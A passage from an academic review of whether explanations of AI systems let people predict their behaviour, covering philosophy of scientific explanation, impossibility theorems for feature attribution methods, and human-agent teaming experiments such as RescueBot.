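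To find out whether its letters help people predict those decisions, it has to test people on new applications. Hein and colleagues say that their scales cannot show whether users have an accurate mental model, and recommend adding questions that test knowledge. Schrills and colleagues likewise propose comparing SIPA scores with measures of performance.

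## Theory: why explanation should, or need not, allow prediction

Testing applicants on new cases can show whether a bank's letters help them predict its decisions, but explaining why the letters work or fail requires a theory of what an explanation gives people. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether a good explanation must also be able to serve as a prediction. More recently, AI researchers have proved that some popular kinds of explanation cannot support certain predictions. Both lines of work bear on the Verhagen framework's claim that explainability enables predictability.

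### Explanations that could have been predictions

When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, explain this by combining facts about the situation with general laws. The facts are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is now in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury expand when warmed, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat slowly. It follows that the glass will widen first, making the mercury drop, and that the mercury will rise once the heat reaches it.

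On this account, an explanation is an argument. Its premises must be true and testable, and they must include at least one general law that the argument needs. The event being explained must follow logically from them. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model; "nomological" comes from the Greek word for law.

Hempel and Oppenheim hold that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, because anyone who had an explanation's premises beforehand could have worked out what would happen. The argument is an explanation if people find the premises after learning that the event happened, and a prediction if they have the premises first. In their view, an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction.

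If the bank's rule can stand in for a law, its message to the refused applicant meets this standard, because the refusal follows from the rule and the applicant's ratio. Many everyday explanations don't meet it. Hempel and Oppenheim mention a car that overturned "because" a tyre burst at high speed. They regard this explanation as incomplete because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. A letter that gives only "your debts" as the reason for a refusal is incomplete in the same way, since many people with debts get loans.

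### Predictions that explain nothing

Hempel later divided the thesis into two claims, as Salmon recounts in the survey *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*. The first is that every explanation could have served as a prediction. The second is that every prediction could serve as an explanation. Several well-known counterexamples count against the second claim.

A sharp drop in a barometer's reading lets people predict a storm but does not explain it, because a fall in air pressure causes both. Sailors could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon long before Newton supplied the causal connection that explained them. Some predictions do not even need a law. Someone who has found many figs from one tree tasteless can predict that the next one will be too.

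Whether an inference explains its conclusion also depends on its direction. Given the sun's angle, people can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow's length. Both calculations fit the deductive-nomological model, but only the first explains its result, because the shadow's length does not explain the pole's height. Similarly, someone who knows the bank's rule can infer from a refusal that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is above 0.35, but the refusal does not explain the ratio.

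The barometer and the flagpole show that people can predict without explaining, so someone who predicts a model well may not understand it. They leave open the claim that matters for AI, that explanations allow prediction. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, a 2022 paper on explainable AI, therefore goes too far when it takes a counterexample to the thesis as proof that prediction and explanation "must have a different logical structure".

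### Explanations of events nobody could foresee

The philosopher Michael Scriven challenged this claim with a medical example. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that develops only in people whose syphilis is untreated. If a patient develops paresis, doctors explain it by the earlier infection. But according to Salmon, only about 25% of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, so the best prediction for any one of them is that they will not.

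Hempel replied that the infection alone does not explain the paresis. Only people who buy a ticket can win a lottery, but buying one does not explain why a particular person won. This reply protects the thesis, but it means doctors would have no explanation for paresis until they found out what distinguishes the quarter of infected patients who develop it.

The example also shows a limit of prediction tests. Learning that someone has untreated syphilis raises the probability of paresis from zero to 25%. That is useful to know, but the best yes-or-no guess is still no, so a test that counts correct guesses would record no gain. The same can happen with a language model that picks its words partly at random. If it gives a certain answer one time in four, even a faithful account of how it arrived at that answer would not justify expecting the same answer next time.

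In another of Scriven's examples, a bridge collapses. Investigators find signs of metal fatigue and rule out excessive load and external damage, so they conclude that fatigue caused the collapse. They could have found the fatigue earlier, but they know it was severe enough to bring the bridge down only because the bridge fell. Hempel answered that if they had known the severity in advance, they could have predicted the collapse. This is correct, but people who don't know the severity in advance still can't make the prediction.

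Explanations of AI decisions often have this form. If a bank refuses a loan and writes "your debts were too high" without stating a limit, the applicant knows only from the refusal that the debts were too high.

Finding a reason that fits a known result is also easier than predicting an unknown one. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* argues that a successful prediction supports a theory more strongly than evidence its proponents already had when they developed it. By the same reasoning, a correct forecast of the loan model's next decision is stronger evidence that someone understands the model than a plausible account of a past refusal.

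### What survives of the thesis

Salmon separates a narrow version of the thesis, which covers only deductive explanations, from a broad one that also covers probabilistic explanations. The paresis example counts against the broad version. In the narrow version, the claim that every explanation could have served as a prediction seems impossible to refute, because it amounts to saying that the conclusion of a valid argument follows from its premises.

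For AI systems, the thesis still supports the claim that people can predict an output if they have the complete rule and all the relevant facts in time, and can carry out the reasoning. Few explanations of AI systems are this complete. Defenders of the thesis can call any explanation that fails to support a prediction "incomplete", but doing so does not help a designer identify which missing details matter.

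Hempel and Oppenheim's thesis also concerns whether people could have predicted the event being explained, whereas most users of an AI system want to predict what it will do with another input. Simulation tests measure how well they can do this. The bank's full rule applies to other applicants as well, but a list of the reasons for one refusal may not.

### What would have happened otherwise

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, makes other cases central to explanation. One of his examples is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire:

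$$E = \frac{1}{2\pi\varepsilon_0}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{r}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the charge per unit of length, $r$ is the distance from the wire, and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. People can use the formula to calculate the field's actual strength and also how it would differ if something changed. Doubling the charge would double the field, and doubling the distance would halve it. Replacing a copper wire with an iron one would make no difference, because the material does not appear in the formula.

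Woodward holds that information explains something if and only if it answers a range of "what if things had been different" questions. On this view, explanation is linked to prediction by definition, because an explanation must contain the answers to at least some questions of the kind that experimenters ask in a counterfactual simulation test.

The barometer still seems to be a problem, because in a sense the storm would not have come if the reading had not dropped. Woodward deals with this by requiring that the change result from an intervention, which alters one variable and affects the outcome only through that variable. Moving the barometer's needle by hand would not bring on a storm, so the reading doesn't explain the storm. Hitchcock and Woodward point out that controlled experiments try to approximate such interventions.

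An explanation also needs a generalization that stays true when people intervene, a property Woodward calls invariance. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, but it is not invariant, because putting a penny in the pocket would not turn it into a dime. An invariant generalization need not be a law of nature, and it may hold only under a limited range of changes.

This suits AI systems better than a requirement for laws. The bank's rule continues to hold when an applicant's income or debts change, so it can explain refusals and help people predict them, even though it is not a law of nature. The rule stops holding if the bank replaces the model. An explanation therefore supports predictions only under certain conditions, and users need to know what those conditions are.

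### Seeing consequences without exact calculation

An explanation can contain the answer to every "what if" question, yet finding an answer can be impractical. Someone with the complete formula for the 500-feature loan model could calculate any decision, but each would take over an hour of arithmetic.

de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, proposes that understanding a phenomenon consists in being able to use a theory to predict how the system will behave. The theory must therefore be intelligible to the people who use it. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, de Regt gives a criterion for this. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms "without performing exact calculations". The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, and whether a theory meets it depends on the scientists' skills.

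Someone who understands the simple loan rule can see that doubling both income and debt payments wouldn't change the decision, even without knowing either figure, because the ratio stays the same. Someone who has only a long list of weights would have to calculate the result twice and compare. But an applicant whose ratio is close to 0.35 would still have to do the division to predict the decision.

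De Regt's account, unlike the Verhagen framework, makes prediction part of understanding. Researchers who adopt it still have to test people's predictions to find out whether a particular explanation produces understanding.

De Regt also disagrees with Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that an explanation's premises be true. He argues that idealized or even fictional models can provide understanding if people can use them to predict. A simple model that imitates a black box might provide such understanding even if the two work differently inside, though Rudin's objection to such imitations still applies.

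### One explanation, two opposite models

Feature attributions are far less complete than the formula for Woodward's wire. They give each feature a single score, and many different models can produce the same scores. Even when a model has only one feature, that feature's score can leave out much of how the model behaves.

Suppose $x$ is income, scaled so that the applicant's income is 1 and a reference income, the baseline, is 0. One bank calculates its credit score with $f(x) = x$ and another with $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$.

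| Income $x$ | $f(x)$ | $g(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 1 (applicant) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

Many attribution methods give each feature a score, so that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for the baseline. Here that difference is 1 for both models, and income is the only feature, so it gets a score of 1 in both.

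An applicant who reads that income contributed +1 will probably expect a higher income to help. This is right for $f$, where raising income to 1.1 raises the output to 1.1, but wrong for $g$, where the same increase lowers the output to 0.88. Both attributions are correct by the method's own standard, but neither shows which way the output will move.

A score of zero can mislead people too. If a third bank uses $h(x) = x - x^2$, the output is 0 at both the baseline and the applicant's income, so income scores 0. But raising income to 1.1 lowers the output to −0.11. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) found this mistake in a study of clinical trials, where researchers took scores close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

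### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such failures are not limited to a few odd functions. Their theorems cover attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input $x$ and its average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and $X$ is an input drawn from the baseline. A method is linear if it scores the parts of a model that are added together separately. If a model adds an income part to a debt part, for example, income must get the score it would get if the income part were the whole model. Completeness alone determines the score when there is only one feature, but with several features it determines only the total of their scores.

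SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods, have both properties. SHAP usually takes its baseline from the training data, such as the bank's past applicants. Integrated Gradients usually starts from a single reference input and adds up the model's response along a straight path to the actual input.

The theorems also rest on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary around the actual input, and the baseline includes at least some inputs outside the region that the user is asking about. One past applicant with a very different income is enough.
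- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour the user might be asking about, near the input, with functions made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

The proof uses the fact that the scores depend on the model's outputs for distant inputs. Take $f$ again, and suppose the user wants to know how the model behaves for incomes between 0.9 and 1.1. If the model's output at the baseline changes from 0 to −4 while its behaviour in this range stays the same, the score rises from 1 to 5. The behaviour in this range could also be reversed without changing the score, if the distant outputs were adjusted to compensate. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any local behaviour can occur with any score.

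Suppose a user sees only a score of 1 and has to say whether a small increase in income will raise or lower the output. If they answer "raise" with probability $p$, they are right with probability $p$ when the model is $f$ and $1-p$ when it is $g$. These probabilities add up to 1 for any $p$, so across the two models the user does no better than by ignoring the score.

The general result has the same form. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer for any model with one behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest for any model with the other:

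$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A perfect method would score 1 on both. Under the theorem, a user who always recognizes one behaviour will, for some model, have no chance of recognizing the other.

This is a worst-case result, so the scores might still be useful for most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider a family of very simple models, $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Suppose $n$ is 2, the baseline inputs average 0, and their squares average 0.75. At $x = 1$, the attribution score is $0.25a - 1$, which is positive only if $a$ is above 4, but the output's slope is $2a - 1$, which is positive whenever $a$ is above 0.5. The score therefore has the wrong sign when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

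They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. This makes it less likely that the theorems apply only to models nobody would build.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems apply to users who rely on the attribution alone. A person who knows that banks rarely penalize higher incomes can guess correctly that the model is more like $f$ than $g$, but that prediction comes from background knowledge rather than the explanation.

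The result does not apply to linear models. If people know that a model is linear, they can tell from the scores how it responds to each feature. Attributions can also work for very small changes if the method uses the gradient, the slope of the output at the actual input. At $x = 1$ the gradient is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so it distinguishes between the two. But the gradient is reliable only near that input. For $g$, it suggests that lowering income would raise the output, whereas cutting income to 0.25 lowers the output to 0.625.

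Running the model many times is more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model with a known limit on how fast its output can change, and ask whether it responds to any of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features changes the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. A bank could run its model this many times, but an applicant usually could not.

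It is also unclear whether more structure in the model or its training could make attributions reliable. Limiting how fast the model's output can change is not enough for complete and linear methods. But it is enough to make counterfactual explanations informative, according to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), which measures how much users learn about a model from an explanation. Without assumptions about the model, neither counterfactual explanations nor SHAP scores are informative in this sense, but SHAP scores become informative if the model is a shallow decision tree. The paper conjectures that such explanations can be useful for every input only when the model is already simple.

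However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant supplies both proof of income and proof of address. SHAP would give each document half the credit for an approval, which suggests that leaving out one would have half the effect of leaving out both. In fact, the bank would refuse the loan in either case. A score for the two documents together would avoid this error, and *Sum-of-Parts* proves a positive result for grouped attributions of this kind.

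Another problem is that when features change together, an attribution method can give importance to one that is unrelated to the outcome. For example, a lending model might estimate salary by adding up all the money that enters an applicant's account and subtracting any transfers that come from the applicant's own savings. These transfers have nothing to do with whether people repay, but subtracting them corrects the total, so an attribution method may give them a negative score. Statisticians call such features suppressors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all attribute importance to them.

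An applicant who sees the negative score might stop moving money from savings. This would not help, because each transfer raises the total and the correction by the same amount. The score correctly reflects what would happen if the transfer figure changed while the total stayed fixed, but applicants cannot make that change. An explanation can therefore be right about the effect of changing a model's input and still mislead people about the effects of their own actions.

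### When an explanation should help

The philosophy and the mathematics suggest that an explanation should help people predict a system's behaviour if it is faithful, covers the new case, and adds something that they did not know and can use. Neither supports the simpler claim that explaining a system makes it predictable.

Faithfulness matters most when people act on an explanation. The bank's false letter about debt can help people predict refusals if applicants from the penalized postcode also tend to have more debt. But debt then predicts refusals without causing them, as a barometer reading predicts the weather. Applicants who pay off their debts in order to qualify will be surprised by the refusal. An unfaithful explanation can therefore improve predictions about ordinary cases while misleading anyone who tries to change the outcome.

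Even a faithful explanation may not cover the new case. The attribution of 1 is correct for $g$ at the applicant's current income, but it doesn't help people predict $g$ at 1.1. Designers can reduce this problem by stating the range in which an explanation holds, such as by telling the applicant that a debt limit of $1,050 applies only at an income of $3,000 a month. If the model is simple enough to have a rule that people can follow, stating that rule is better still.

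The user must also learn something new from the explanation. Most applicants already expect heavy debts to count against them, so reading only this in a letter will not change their predictions. Learning that the limit is 35% of income lets them predict cases they were unsure about.

People must also be able to use what an explanation tells them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* raises a similar objection to the idea that everyday explanations work because of a hidden argument from laws. People who have never heard of that argument cannot get their understanding from it, so an explanation must work through something they can grasp. Most applicants could not grasp a list of 500 weights, so it would not work as an explanation for them.

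## Experiments with people working alongside software agents

Someone searching a building with a robot gets its explanations as chat messages in the middle of other work and may not read them, whereas an applicant can reread a bank's letter and look up a word. Few experiments with such teams test whether people can predict what the robot will do. Most measure what people know about the robot at a given moment, how well they feel they understand it, or how well the team performs.

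### The RescueBot experiment

The most direct test of the Verhagen framework is a 2022 experiment by Verhagen and colleagues, in which 72 people each teamed up with a simulated robot called RescueBot. Each pair moved around a two-dimensional map of nine areas containing 28 people and pets, and had ten minutes to bring the eight injured ones to a drop zone in a set order.

RescueBot followed the same hand-written rules for every participant. Only its messages differed, with 18 participants for each of four styles. The silent robot sent only the requests for help that the task required. The transparent robot reported what it knew, did and decided. The explainable robot sent the same reports with reasons. The adaptive robot gave most reasons only once and sent only the most important messages in the last five minutes. Because the researchers programmed both the rules and the reasons, the faithfulness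 of the explanations is less of a concern than it is with a neural network.

Verhagen's dissertation, which reprints the study, lists all 14 message templates. Filled in with an area and a victim, four of them read:

| Transparent robot | Words the explainable robot adds |
|---|---|
| Moving to area 3 | to pick up the boy |
| Moving to area 3 | to search for the boy and because it is the closest unsearched area |
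| You should pick up the woman in area 3 | because I am forbidden to carry critically injured adults |
| Found the boy in area 3 | because I am traversing the whole area |

Each participant did the task twice. At low interdependence, the human and the robot each had their own drop zone and four victims, so they could mostly work separately. At high interdependence, they shared one drop zone and one list of eight victims. RescueBot also needed the human's help in this version because it could not carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls.

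### Freezing the task to ask questions

The researchers tested what participants knew about the robot with Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which they had proposed using in 2021. In SAGAT, the experimenter pauses a simulation and asks participants factual questions about it.

Verhagen and colleagues stopped each round twice, first after two to three minutes and again up to two minutes later. Each time, they asked participants the same eight questions, including which areas RescueBot had searched and what it was doing now. Participants marked the robot's location on a map and chose from five options for the other questions, so someone who guessed every answer would get a little under 20% right.

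| Average share of correct answers | Silent | Transparent | Explainable | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low interdependence | 18.1% | 42.4% | 47.1% | 44.1% |
| High interdependence | 56.3% | 59.1% | 70.9% | 68.9% |

At low interdependence, people with the silent robot did no better than guessing, and people with each of the other three styles did significantly better than those with the silent robot. At high interdependence, only people with the explainable robot did significantly better than those with the silent one.

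The second row somewhat favours explanation, but it does not establish that explanation achieved something disclosure could not, because Verhagen and colleagues found no significant difference between the explainable and transparent robots. Their published averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.02 for this difference taken alone, and about 0.12 after correction for the six possible comparisons between four styles.

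The researchers also write that only repeated explanations raised awareness above the silent robot's level. That conclusion relies heavily on a gap of two percentage points between the explainable and adaptive styles. The adaptive robot's lead over the silent one narrowly missed significance (corrected p-value of about 0.08). Both freezes came in the first five minutes, before the adaptive robot started to drop messages, so its score mainly reflects the effect of giving most reasons once. People may well need to hear only once that a robot is forbidden to carry critically injured adults.

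### What the eight questions asked

None of the questions was about why the robot did something. Most were about perception, such as which victims it had found, and participants could answer these as well when the robot only disclosed its findings as when it explained them. This made it hard for the test to support Claim 1 of the framework, that explainability gives users more knowledge than transparency, because participants had few chances to show any extra knowledge.

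Two questions at high interdependence, however, asked which victims RescueBot could not carry and which it could not identify, and the explainable robot stated both when it gave its reasons. Participants with the transparent robot had to infer the answers from its requests for help. The two questions were worth 25 percentage points, and the explainable robot led the transparent one by only 11.8 points, or about one question in eight. The lead could therefore come entirely from people repeating what the robot had told them, but the published results give only total scores, so readers cannot check this.

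Only one question, in the low-interdependence version, was about what the robot would do next. Even that question was not a clean test of prediction, because the explanation could again leak the answer. A robot that reports "Moving to area 3" might be going there to search or to collect someone, but one that adds "to pick up the boy" has stated its next action.

The jump from 18.1% to 56.3% with the silent robot is harder to explain. Part of it may come from the questions, three of which differed between the two versions, and part from the robot's requests for help. Verhagen and colleagues doubt that the requests account for all of it, and suggest that people watch a teammate more closely when they depend on it. This is consistent with another experiment in Verhagen's dissertation, with 80 participants, in which people's trust in a robot followed its actual trustworthiness most closely in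 teams that carried out actions jointly.

People who rely on watching a robot can still misunderstand how it works. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, a US Army report by Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022), recounts a 2003 study in which Fong and colleagues let people question a robot that they were guiding through a congested area. Nobody started a conversation, because they all thought they could tell the robot's state from its performance, but their answers to the experimenters afterwards revealed misconceptions about how it worked.

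### Perceived understanding, with everyone counted twice

After both rounds, the RescueBot participants rated how well they understood the robot. Ratings were higher for every robot that communicated than for the silent one, but ratings for the explainable robot were not significantly higher than those for the transparent robot.

The published figures contain an error. Verhagen and colleagues ranked the ratings from lowest to highest and compared each group's average rank. With 72 participants, ranks run from 1 to 72 and average 36.5. But the reported averages are 32.7 for the silent robot, 73.8 for the transparent one, 89.7 for the adaptive one and 93.7 for the explainable one. Three of these exceed 72, and the four together average 72.5, the average rank for 144 ratings. Participants filled in this questionnaire only once, so the analysis apparently counted each of them twice.

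A second figure supports the same conclusion. To check whether the order of the two rounds mattered, the researchers used a test that compares every person in one group with every person in the other. Two groups of 36 make 1,296 pairs, so the statistic cannot exceed 1,296, but they report 2,392 for perceived understanding. The 2026 dissertation reprints all these numbers unchanged.

Counting people twice makes differences look more certain than they are, but the conclusions here still hold. With 72 ratings, the statistic for the overall difference between styles falls from 48.3 to about 24, still far beyond what chance would produce. The p-value for the transparent robot against the silent one rises from below 0.0005 to about 0.02. The difference between the explainable and transparent robots is even further from significance, but with only 18 people per group, the study could easily have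 missed a moderate benefit.

### Whether the team did better

Claim 2 of the framework is that more knowledge of the system improves team performance. Verhagen and colleagues scored performance as the average of three percentages: time left, victims rescued, and victims delivered in the right order. They report no significant effect of communication style on this score.

People who knew more about the robot were on teams that performed better. At high interdependence, each extra percentage point of situation awareness was associated with an extra 0.27 points of performance, compared with 0.10 at low interdependence. If knowledge caused the improvement, the explainable robot's 11.8-point lead over the transparent one in situation awareness would raise performance by about 3 points, which is too small a difference to detect reliably with groups of this size. Causation could also run the other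 way, since people who find the game easy have more attention to spare for their teammate.

Reasons did change how people divided the work. Participants with the explainable or adaptive robot more often found a victim first and then left the rescue to RescueBot than those with the silent one. They also did this more with the adaptive robot than with the transparent one. Verhagen and colleagues suspect that people took "to pick up the boy" to mean that the robot would take care of the boy, so they could do something else. That would benefit a team, though people got this benefit by reading the robot's plan rather than working out what it would do.

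### A test of prediction itself

Nagy, Verhagen and colleagues (2021) did ask people for predictions in *Influence of shared information on predictability in human-agent teams*, a bachelor's thesis project. Twenty-seven people played Blocks World for Teams, a game in which a human and a software agent search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a fixed order. The experimenter paused the game just before the agent acted and asked, for example, which room it would enter or which block it would pick up next. An answer was right if it matched what the agent then did. After a pilot with two people, the researchers fixed the timing of the pauses in advance, partly so that the agent's latest message would not reveal the answer.

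| What the agent shared | Participants | Correct predictions | Rated predictability (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it knew about the rooms and blocks | 7 | 82.4% | 4.1 |
| Its actions | 7 | 88.6% | 4.2 |
| Both | 7 | 85.0% | 3.9 |
| Both, with explanations | 6 | 89.2% | 4.1 |

The differences are small and not significant. The thesis reports a p-value of 1.31369 for the correct predictions, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Its other statistics are consistent with one another and give a p-value of about 0.87.

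Participants probably scored too high for explanations to help much, which is known as a ceiling effect. Nagy and colleagues suspect that the task was too simple, and note that people predicted correctly even before the agent had sent any messages. They could do this because the blocks have a fixed order, so anyone who knows it can usually tell which one the agent will look for next, and because there is only one sensible thing to do with a block after picking it up. Of the four kinds of question, only the one about the next room depended much on this particular agent, which started by exploring in random order.

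The experiment was unlikely to detect a benefit from explanations. With groups of six or seven and scores this scattered, explanations would have had to raise accuracy by nearly 30 points to give the researchers a good chance of detecting the effect. The group that got the same information without explanations already scored 85%, which left room for a gain of only 15 points. There was also no silent agent for comparison, so the results do not show whether disclosure helped people predict, which Claim 3 of the framework denies.

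Nagy and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.47 between correct predictions and ratings of predictability. Correlating the four group averages in the table gives the same number, so it does not show whether the individuals who felt able to predict the agent were the ones who could. Nagy and colleagues describe a second correlation, of 0.72, as a link between prediction and efficiency. It also matches the group averages, and since they measured efficiency by the time taken, it means that the groups with better predictions were slower.

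### When reasons count as transparency

Much of the older research on human-agent teams comes from the US Army and uses "transparency" in a wider sense. In 2014, Chen and colleagues proposed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which sets out what an agent should tell people to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Sanneman and Shah use the same levels in their scheme but call the information "explanation". Verhagen and colleagues draw on that scheme for their own measure.

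| Endsley's level | Chen and colleagues: transparency about | Sanneman and Shah: explanation of | Verhagen framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Goals and current actions | What the system did | Transparency |
| Comprehension | Reasons | Why it did so | Explainability |
| Projection | Expected outcomes and uncertainty | What it might do next | Transparency, if the system announces it |

An experiment that varies transparency in Chen's sense may therefore vary whether the agent explains itself. It may also vary whether the agent forecasts its own results or leaves that to the user. Such results cannot be evidence for or against Claim 3, which concerns disclosure without reasons.

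Verhagen and colleagues summarise several such experiments by Mercado, Selkowitz, Wright, Chen and their co-workers, and report broad agreement that operators perform better and trust the system more when it shares more of its reasoning, with no increase in workload. In all of them the system assisted the human, so operator performance there is a different measure from the performance of a team in which the robot does half the rescue work.

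A later chapter of Verhagen's dissertation gives a slightly different account of this literature. It cites three of the same works, and a 2020 review of human-autonomy teaming by O'Neill and colleagues, to support the view that transparency and explanations often improve awareness, trust and performance but also increase workload. People working with RescueBot showed no sign of extra workload, though its reasons were only a few words long.

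Wright and colleagues similarly report that, in the Army research, agents that communicated their goals, motivations, projected outcomes and uncertainty earned more trust and seemed more intelligent and humanlike to their teammates. Seeming more intelligent can also be a drawback, because people may then expect the agent to reason as they would. In Wright and colleagues' own experiment, 32 people monitored a street while a robot searched a building, and a display showed the robot's current goal, its priority and its projected loss. But the experiment compared directive and nondirective communication, so the results do not show what effect the projections had. Participants' workload affected their performance more than the robot's communication style did.

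Other researchers have varied what agents share in the blocks game. Li, Sun and Miller found that when the task required joint actions, an agent that shared only its goals was more effective than one that also shared what it knew about the world. Harbers and colleagues found that explanations improved people's experience of working with an agent but did not always improve the team's performance.

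### Explanations fitted to the person

RescueBot's explanations may have helped so little because they weren't chosen to suit the listener. Kap (2022), in *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, tested this with 46 people who led a simulated search and rescue team. An earlier survey had shown which type of explanation people ranked highest in each kind of situation. Kap compared an agent that used the types suited to a team leader with one that picked types at random.

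Leaders who got the fitted explanations trusted the agent more, were more satisfied with its explanations and found it easier to understand. Kap could not conclude that the fitted explanations also improved situation awareness or team performance. As in the restaurant-review study, the effects appeared in what people said about the agent but not in the objective measures. Both agents gave explanations, so the experiment compared types of explanation and did not test whether giving one helps.

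### Agents that hand over difficult decisions

A later experiment in the dissertation contains a rule that participants could in principle have learned. Verhagen had 72 people fight simulated fires with two agents in turn. Whenever a decision came up, the agent estimated how morally sensitive it was, on a scale from 0 to 6. It decided for itself if the estimate was low enough and otherwise left the decision to the human, who could always overrule this division of labour. For the decision whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured person, the estimate was:

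$$M = 6.47 - 0.050R - 1.91T - 0.48D$$

Here $R$ is the number of minutes the building can still withstand the fire. $T$ is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold, and $D$ is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire; otherwise each is 0. With 50 minutes left, a high temperature and a distant victim, $M$ is 3.97. The less autonomous agent handed decisions to the human when $M$ was above 3.5, so it would hand over this one. The more autonomous agent had a limit of 5.0, so it would decide for itself. With 20 minutes left, $M$ rises to 5.47 and both agents would hand the decision over.

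All participants saw the estimate each time. One group saw nothing more, a second also saw SHAP scores showing how much each feature had contributed to the estimate, and a third saw the possible consequences of each option. SHAP scores are informative here because the formula is linear.

One agent left 71% of the decisions to participants and the other left 19%, but only 53% of participants noticed that the agents differed. Verhagen did not ask participants to predict who would get the next decision, but those who missed such a large difference would probably have predicted this poorly. One participant who had seen only the estimates did not understand how the agent calculated them, and judged each situation separately.

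Explanations that showed possible consequences led participants to take decisions away from the agent more often, especially sensitive ones. Verhagen interprets this as greater moral responsibility. That may be right, but it doesn't require a better understanding of how the agent works, since being told that someone might die is a reason to take over from any agent. There was no evidence that the type of explanation changed participants' overall score for control over the agents, which depended partly on factual questions about the agents' behaviour. Poor understanding of the agent was the most common reason for a low score.

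The dissertation's last experiment uses a physical robot that maps a smoky building. The robot proposes three destinations, shows a chart of the factors behind its ranking, and drives to the one its operator picks. Only four people tried it in person, and two of them hardly used the chart. One participant trusted the robot more because it "really went to the cell it said". In the framework's terms, this is predictability from disclosure. When the same people steered the robot with a joystick, two of the four found it unpredictable, so a comparison between the two systems reflects the quality of the controls as well as the robot's explanations. Another 26 people, who only watched videos, thought an operator would be less aware of the situation with the new system than with the joystick.

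### Explanations also add information

The explainable RescueBot gave people all the information the transparent one did, and more. If its partners knew more, the cause might be the reasons themselves, the additional facts, or the greater attention that longer messages may attract. Nagy's design partly separates these possibilities because it includes agents that share more information without explaining it. Accuracy was 88.6% with reports of actions alone, 85.0% with facts about the rooms added, and 89.2% with explanations added to both, but differences this small in groups of six or seven mean very little.

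The confound hardly matters to a designer who only wants people to know more, since adding reasons is sensible either way. It does matter for the framework's claim that clarifying information enables prediction and disclosing it does not.

The message "Moving to area 3 because it is the closest unsearched area" contains a fact about area 3 and a claim that this fact is why the robot is going there. A fair comparison would be a second robot that gives the fact without the claim: "Moving to area 3. Area 3 is the closest unsearched area." Most people would infer the "because", and the two robots would then be equally predictable. If so, much of the benefit that the framework credits to explanation would come from choosing the right facts to disclose.

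A defender of the framework could reply that people left to infer the connection will sometimes get it wrong. Experimenters could test this with facts that allow more than one reading. Suppose area 3 is both the closest unsearched area and the largest, and the robot mentions both facts. A robot that chooses by distance and one that chooses by size would disclose the same facts, so only a stated reason would distinguish them. The experimenters would then freeze the game when the robot has to choose between a small area nearby and a large one further away. People who had heard the reason should predict the choice better than people who had heard only the facts.

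RescueBot's rules would allow a similar test without new programming. When the robot has no location for the next victim, it goes to the closest unsearched area, unless its partner has announced a search there. Then it goes to the next closest. The explainable robot's messages give the rule but not the exception. Experimenters could stop the game as the robot delivers a victim and ask the participant where it will search next, then ask again after the participant has announced a search of that area. The second answer would show whether people can apply the robot's stated reason to a case it never explained.

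## Experiments in which people predict a classifier's output

Classifiers allow a cleaner test of prediction than robot teammates do, because no announced plans or shared work can affect the result. Most early tests found that explanations gave little or no help. In 2018, Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied a model that answers questions about pictures, and showed people heatmaps of the image regions behind its answers. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) report in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* that the heatmaps did not help people predict the answers better, even when people could see the heatmaps while predicting.

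### Five kinds of explanation

Two years later, Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used personal records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw one of these kinds of explanation:

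- LIME listed the five features that mattered most near the input, with their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the same output very likely.
- Decision boundary changed the input step by step until the output flipped.
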